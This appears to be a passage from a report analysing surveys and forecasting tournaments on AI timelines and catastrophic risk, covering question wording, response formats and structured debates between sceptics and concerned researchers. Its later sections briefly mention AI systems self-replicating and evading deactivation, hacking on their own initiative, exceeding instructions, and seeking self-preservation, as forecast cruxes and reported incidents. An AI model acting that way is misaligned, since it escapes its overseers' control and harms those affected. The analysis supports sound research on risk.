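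Grace and colleagues do not know the reason for the 69-year gap. Respondents who got the question about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon at work may bring difficulties to mind that the phrase "every task" does not. The question about tasks also included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, but that difference seems far too small to explain the gap.

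Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found that seven gave at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the earlier date, the one for tasks, and one gave both, so readers have mostly seen the earlier date.

Adamczewski recommends combining the two sets of answers, which gives 2073. This makes it harder to pick whichever date suits an argument, but 2073 is a compromise between contradictory answers and may be nobody's actual view. His other recommendation, to report a range and show how much people disagree, is more useful. The range runs from a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. A quarter of respondents gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

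### Years or probabilities?

AI Impacts also varied the format. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until an event would be, for example, 50% likely. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within a set number of years. Adamczewski lists the median answers before any statistical processing:

| Machines outperform people | Respondents who gave a number of years | Respondents who gave a probability |
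|---|---|---|
| At every task | 50% likely within 20 years | 30% likely within 20 years, 50% within 40 years |
| In every occupation | 10% likely within 40 years, 50% within 70 years | 2% likely within 20 years, 10% within 50 years |

For tasks, the date with even odds was twice as far away when people gave probabilities rather than dates. For occupations, one group gave a 10% chance within 50 years, and the other gave the same chance within 40. AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, had already found this effect. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) calls the two formats logically equivalent but reports no clear guidance on which is more accurate.

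The question format affects comparisons between surveys. The Summit organisers asked for the year in which AGI would be 50% likely, the format that produces earlier dates, and got a median of 2033. The AI Impacts date of 2047 combines both formats. Among AI Impacts respondents who answered in the Summit's format, the 50% date was 17 years away, or about 2040. Comparing only answers in that format reduces the gap between the surveys from 14 years to about seven. Differences in how the surveys defined human-level AI could explain some of the remaining gap.

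### What is on the list

Three of the six options in the 2020 survey of safety and governance researchers were kinds of misaligned AI. Respondents gave these three an average of 49% in total, close to the 50% that an equal split across all six options would have produced. This may be a coincidence, since most individual answers were far from even. But people tend to spread probability across whatever options a question offers, which psychologists call partition dependence. If the list had contained one kind of misaligned AI and three kinds of misuse, the average for misalignment might well have been lower.

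If a survey's list leaves out a source of risk, respondents have to count it under "other". The 2020 survey required a probability for "other", which got 25%. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, adding a scenario was optional, and only 115 of 1,345 people did so. None of that survey's eleven scenarios mentioned a war between states or a race between developers, so it provides almost no evidence of how many researchers fear competition.

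Surveys also use the word "misuse" differently. In the UCL survey, it would include a doctor trusting a chatbot's wrong diagnosis, whereas in the 2020 survey it covered only the deliberate use of AI to cause a catastrophe. The 9.9% of UCL answers under "misuse" are therefore only weak evidence that researchers fear terrorists or dictators. The UCL figure for malicious use is closer to what most safety researchers mean by "misuse".

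### Predicting other people's answers

Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, so in its 2022 tournament the Forecasting Research Institute also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, hoping to reward those who understood other people's views. The participants who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the fifth of superforecasters who predicted others' answers most accurately put the risk of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while the least accurate fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

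The paper suggests that the participants who best predicted others' answers plausibly also had the best understanding of their opponents' arguments, which would be a reason to trust their lower estimates. But people often assume that others think as they do, so someone whose own estimate was close to most other participants' could have predicted their answers well without any special insight. Someone with an unusual view would have predicted badly even if that view was right.

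The institute asked its LEAP panel an indirect question about AI progress, which led to a mistake in its report. It asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the best match for what had happened. The institute first reported that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance. After readers objected, it corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose that scenario.

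A forecaster's prediction of the share of votes a scenario will get can differ from the probability they give that scenario. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 95% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. LEAP's scoring rule penalises the square of the error, so the forecaster's best answer is the average of those shares weighted by the chance of each, which is 9.5% + 13.5% = 23%. A forecaster who expected the panel to be unanimous and correct would answer 23% only if they gave rapid progress a 23% chance. At least one respondent has said he misread the question, so the answers probably mix predicted vote shares with probabilities.

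The rough estimate of a 4% to 8% risk of catastrophe by 2100 treats these shares as probabilities. If the real chance of rapid progress were 10%, and the moderate scenario were more likely by the same amount that rapid progress was less likely, the range would be about 3% to 8%. Treating the shares as probabilities is therefore a mistake that affects expectations of AI progress more than the estimate of risk.

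The institute sensibly chose a question that lets LEAP reward accurate forecasts. The panel's votes will be easy to count, even if people still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. The institute could also have asked for each person's own probability without losing this advantage.

People also disagreed about how ambitious the slow scenario was. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person around eight hours, and robots in some homes can load a dishwasher. One critic thought this far too ambitious for the slowest option, since anyone who expected less had to choose it anyway. But a member of the LEAP team said some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. People who expected less than the scenario described and people who thought it had already happened could have chosen the same option while disagreeing about what AI can do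 now.

### Percentages or odds?

Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. In a follow-up, the institute asked people from the same sample to answer in the form "1 in X" and showed them examples, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn will become US president. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause, a 750,000-fold drop, and 1 in 30 million for AI.

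The institute changed the scale and added the examples at the same time, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. People answering in percentages may think only of whole numbers, which makes 1% their smallest answer above zero. The examples may also have lowered the answers. The new medians are not far from the odds of becoming president, which suggests that some people used that example as a guide. If they did, the estimate of 1 in 30 million is no more trustworthy than the estimate of 2%.

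AI Impacts doubts that a similar effect explains its own results. Someone who believed in a one-in-a-million chance would probably write 0% or 1%, not 5%, and many of its respondents gave 10% or more. Those who had thought a lot about the subject, and had presumably seen other examples of rare events, gave estimates similar to or slightly higher than everyone else's. These are good reasons to think that AI researchers' answers would not fall as far as the graduates' did. But even a much smaller fall could change the debate, since a reduction by a factor of 1,000 would turn 5% into 1 in 20,000.

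The experiment did not test experts or superforecasters, who have more practice with probabilities. Ezra Karger told 80,000 Hours that nobody knows a good way to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, so the tournament's figures could be too high or too low. The differences between its groups are probably more reliable, because everyone answered on the same scale.

### A better survey

A survey could avoid most of these faults by combining methods that existing surveys have used separately:

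- **Respondents.** The organisers invite everyone on a published list, including authors at AI ethics conferences and staff at safety organisations. They report results for each group separately, along with how many people they invited and how many started, finished and entered the analysis. They offer a random sample of those who decline a much larger payment to answer a few questions.
- **Open question first.** Respondents name the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe before they see any list. Two people sort the answers independently and publish the results for both broad and narrow categories.
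- **A balanced list.** Respondents then divide the probability among misaligned takeover, terrorism, AI-enabled human takeover, war, gradual loss of control and "other", each with a one-sentence definition. Half of them see a version that splits the categories differently.
- **Separate questions about likelihood and priority.** Respondents say how likely each catastrophe is by a given date, with extinction and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes. They also say where the next million dollars should go.
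- **Random formats.** Some people give years and others give probabilities, and some use percentages while others use odds. The organisers publish the results for each format before combining them.
- **Direct questions about speed.** Everyone gives their own forecast of when AGI will arrive and how long takeoff will last. Predictions of other people's answers go in a separate question.

Splitting people into random groups works well with thousands of AI researchers, but the safety field is much smaller. If a survey split 60 safety researchers into two groups of 30, the margin of error on a percentage would be up to 18 points in each group. It would be better for all 60 to answer both versions of the questions a few weeks apart, which would also show how much each person's answers depend on the wording.

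## Can argument or evidence narrow the disagreement?

Argument has narrowed the disagreement very little. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views of AI risk for eight weeks. The concerned group's median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The sceptics could summarise the arguments they rejected, so ignorance doesn't explain the gap well. Track records don't show whom to trust either, because experts and superforecasters have been about equally accurate on short-range questions, and their accuracy has had no clear link to their views on catastrophe.

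### Four months of debate in 2022

The 2022 tournament was an early test of whether argument changes people's estimates. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, participants first made forecasts alone and then discussed them with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts. The organisers then merged the groups so that superforecasters and experts could debate each other.

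*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that few participants changed their minds and neither side materially moved the other's views, even though participants could earn money by persuading others.

In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, some participants blamed the format, describing slow written exchanges with a dozen mostly anonymous users. One recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback. Another wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. In addition, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

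### Eight weeks of structured argument in 2023

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up that removed several of these obstacles. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

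Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and could question specialists from organisations such as DeepMind.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
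| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited the political response to AI risk that followed the release of GPT-4, so news probably explains much of the change. A fourth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover, so that participant's lower estimate did not reflect greater optimism. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

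That shift from catastrophe to takeover was possible because the project defined catastrophe narrowly. It counted only extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A takeover that left billions of people alive but powerless would not count. One reader of the institute's summary, who otherwise agreed with the concerned group, thought extinction was only about a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

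The project also provides little evidence about people who are undecided. The sceptics' estimates had stayed below 1% through a tournament full of arguments about extinction, and the organisers had picked the concerned participants partly because they expected them to give high estimates. Argument might change the estimates of less committed people more.

### What would change their minds?

Participants and staff came up with about 250 events that might happen by 2030 and change people's estimates. For the most promising ones, participants gave the chance of the event and their estimate of existential catastrophe if it happened. These are the medians for five of them:

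| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other and fight for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
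| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Experts agree on a solution to alignment that should work in principle | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |

The METR question would reduce the disagreement between the two sides the most. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR finds these abilities, the concerned participant would rise to 30.5% and the sceptic would barely move, widening the gap to about 30 points. If METR doesn't find them, the concerned participant would fall to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19 points. Both think the second result is more likely, so on average the answer would reduce their disagreement by about 5%, or slightly more than one percentage point.

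The expected effect is small partly because someone's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. A sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of rising to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. But if METR found these abilities, it would be a surprise, and the median sceptic's estimate would rise about tenfold.

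For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people who think like them would change their minds. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not change their views at all if those researchers became less worried. The concerned group also wanted to know about progress in alignment, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power. The median person in either group would not have changed their view based on the answers to six questions, including whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require tests before companies deploy AI.

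People may be poor judges of what would change their minds. The concerned group estimated the probability of existential catastrophe after two separate incidents in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people. Its median estimate was 37% after about ten minutes' thought, but 17% when the group spent about an hour on a similar question.

Even a clear event can leave room for argument. One question was whether developers would try to disable an expensive AI system after it showed power-seeking behaviour, such as hacking on its own initiative. The sceptics gave this a 5% chance and the concerned group 30%. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked another company, and OpenAI separately withdrew an internal model that had exceeded its instructions. A concerned participant might count this as a yes, while a sceptic might object that OpenAI soon restored the model. Rosenberg and colleagues had foreseen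 this problem, noting that people who doubt the danger tend to expect such an event to meet the criteria only technically.

### More agreement over a thousand years

The two groups were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI: human extinction, the loss of half the population, or average well-being below 4 on a scale of 10.

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
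|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The rows are separate medians, so they don't add up exactly. Before 2100, the concerned group's estimate is about five times the sceptics', compared with more than 150 times for existential catastrophe. The narrow definition of existential catastrophe therefore accounts for much of the apparent gap, but a large disagreement remains. The concerned group gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of people before 2100, and the sceptics gave 1%.

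Timing explains more of the gap. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics expected some important tasks to need people for much longer, and thought robots would improve more slowly than software. They also gave a 20% chance that society would develop powerful AI but not use it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

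These differences in probability don't always lead to different policies. One sceptic said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance. Still, someone who expects most of the danger after 2200 has less reason to accept burdensome restrictions now.

Sceptics and concerned participants began from different starting points. Sceptics listed the many things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and assumed that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants listed the many things that would have to go right for humanity to survive, and compared AI to humans, whose arrival wiped out many large mammals. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which suggests that a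 general outlook affects the answers.

New evidence may not settle such a disagreement, as CSET's workshop found for takeoff speed. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how their estimate of the risk would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a year by 2070. Ten said it would rise, eight said it would fall, and four said it would stay the same. Some saw such growth as a sign that people could control very powerful AI, and others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was on its way.

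### Do sceptics lack information?

Field's 2025 survey of 111 experts is often relevant when people suspect that sceptics haven't read the arguments. Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off and that others overstated the risks. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect systems to try to preserve themselves and to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

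The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the safety literature. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. (The abstract's claim that only 21% had heard of the term is therefore too strong.) Field also asked about "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people. Among those who knew this term, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

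Field then tested whether reading would change people's views. Each respondent read one of four randomly chosen passages: Stuart Russell on alignment, an essay by Bill Joy on the dangers of new technologies, a dramatic scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Reading a short passage also teaches people much less about a field than studying it would.

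The correlation between knowledge and concern doesn't show that ignorance causes scepticism. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so concern may lead to knowledge instead. Field emailed 1,090 people, and only about 10% replied. If well-read sceptics were tired of the subject and ignored the survey, the sceptics who replied would be less informed, on average, than sceptics in general.

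The small group of safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship, could also produce much of the correlation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a survey includes ten safety researchers who all know a term and all take the risks seriously. It also includes 90 other experts, 12 of whom know the term. Half of those 12 call the risks overstated, and so do half of the other 78. Overall, 27% of those who know the term call the risks overstated, compared with 50% of those who don't, even though knowing the term makes no difference to anyone outside the safety group.

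The link Field found was weak in any case. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. People can also hold an idea without knowing its name, and 51% of respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about standard machine-learning methods, so a sceptic could use the same reasoning to claim that worry comes from ignorance of how AI works.

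The 2023 project is better evidence on this point. After a median of 80 hours of reading and debate, the sceptics summarised the case for concern much as the concerned group did, but they remained sceptical. Some experts probably dismiss AI risk because they haven't heard the arguments, but information alone is unlikely to persuade most people who have studied the arguments and disagree.

### Do track records show whom to trust?

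If one side had predicted the recent past much better, that would be a reason to listen to it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that resolved first. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had nearly identical accuracy. Both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

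Experts did better on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best AI score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best AI score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

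However, experts may have done better on AI partly because they expected faster change in general. On climate technology, where progress was slow, they were further off than superforecasters. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median expert had forecast 0.60 million and the median superforecaster 0.32 million.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes contests that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt began in 2021, in which forecasters underestimated AI progress on difficult tests. In a follow-up contest for 2023, forecasters underestimated progress again, and AI experts underestimated it even more.

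More recent forecasts have been less one-sided. Epoch AI analysed predictions for 2025 by 421 people, most of whom were worried about AI and expected human-level AI soon. Their median forecast for the top score on a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their median was too high on one programming test and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. They also expected three leading AI companies to reach combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

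Views can change as evidence comes in. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panellists in summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, how large AI's impact would be by 2040. They used a ten-level scale with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between the groups from 0.36 to 0.17. But 74% of respondents stayed within one level of their first answer, and the question was about the size of AI's impact, not whether it would be catastrophic.

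So far, neither side of the argument about catastrophe has forecast more accurately than the other. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

This is unsurprising, because a forecast of test scores covers only one part of the case for catastrophe. The first of Carlsmith's six steps is that dangerous AI systems become possible and affordable to build. If rapid progress made that step certain and changed nothing else, his overall estimate would rise only from 5% to about 8%. The sceptics in the 2023 project already put the chance of very capable AI by 2100 at 90%, so certainty would raise their estimate even less. Faster progress could also make the later steps more likely, such as AI systems seeking power and people failing to stop them, but researchers disagree about how much.

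Many more of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. The most useful ones for this debate would be about what happens after an AI system misbehaves, such as how quickly its developer notices and whether governments act.
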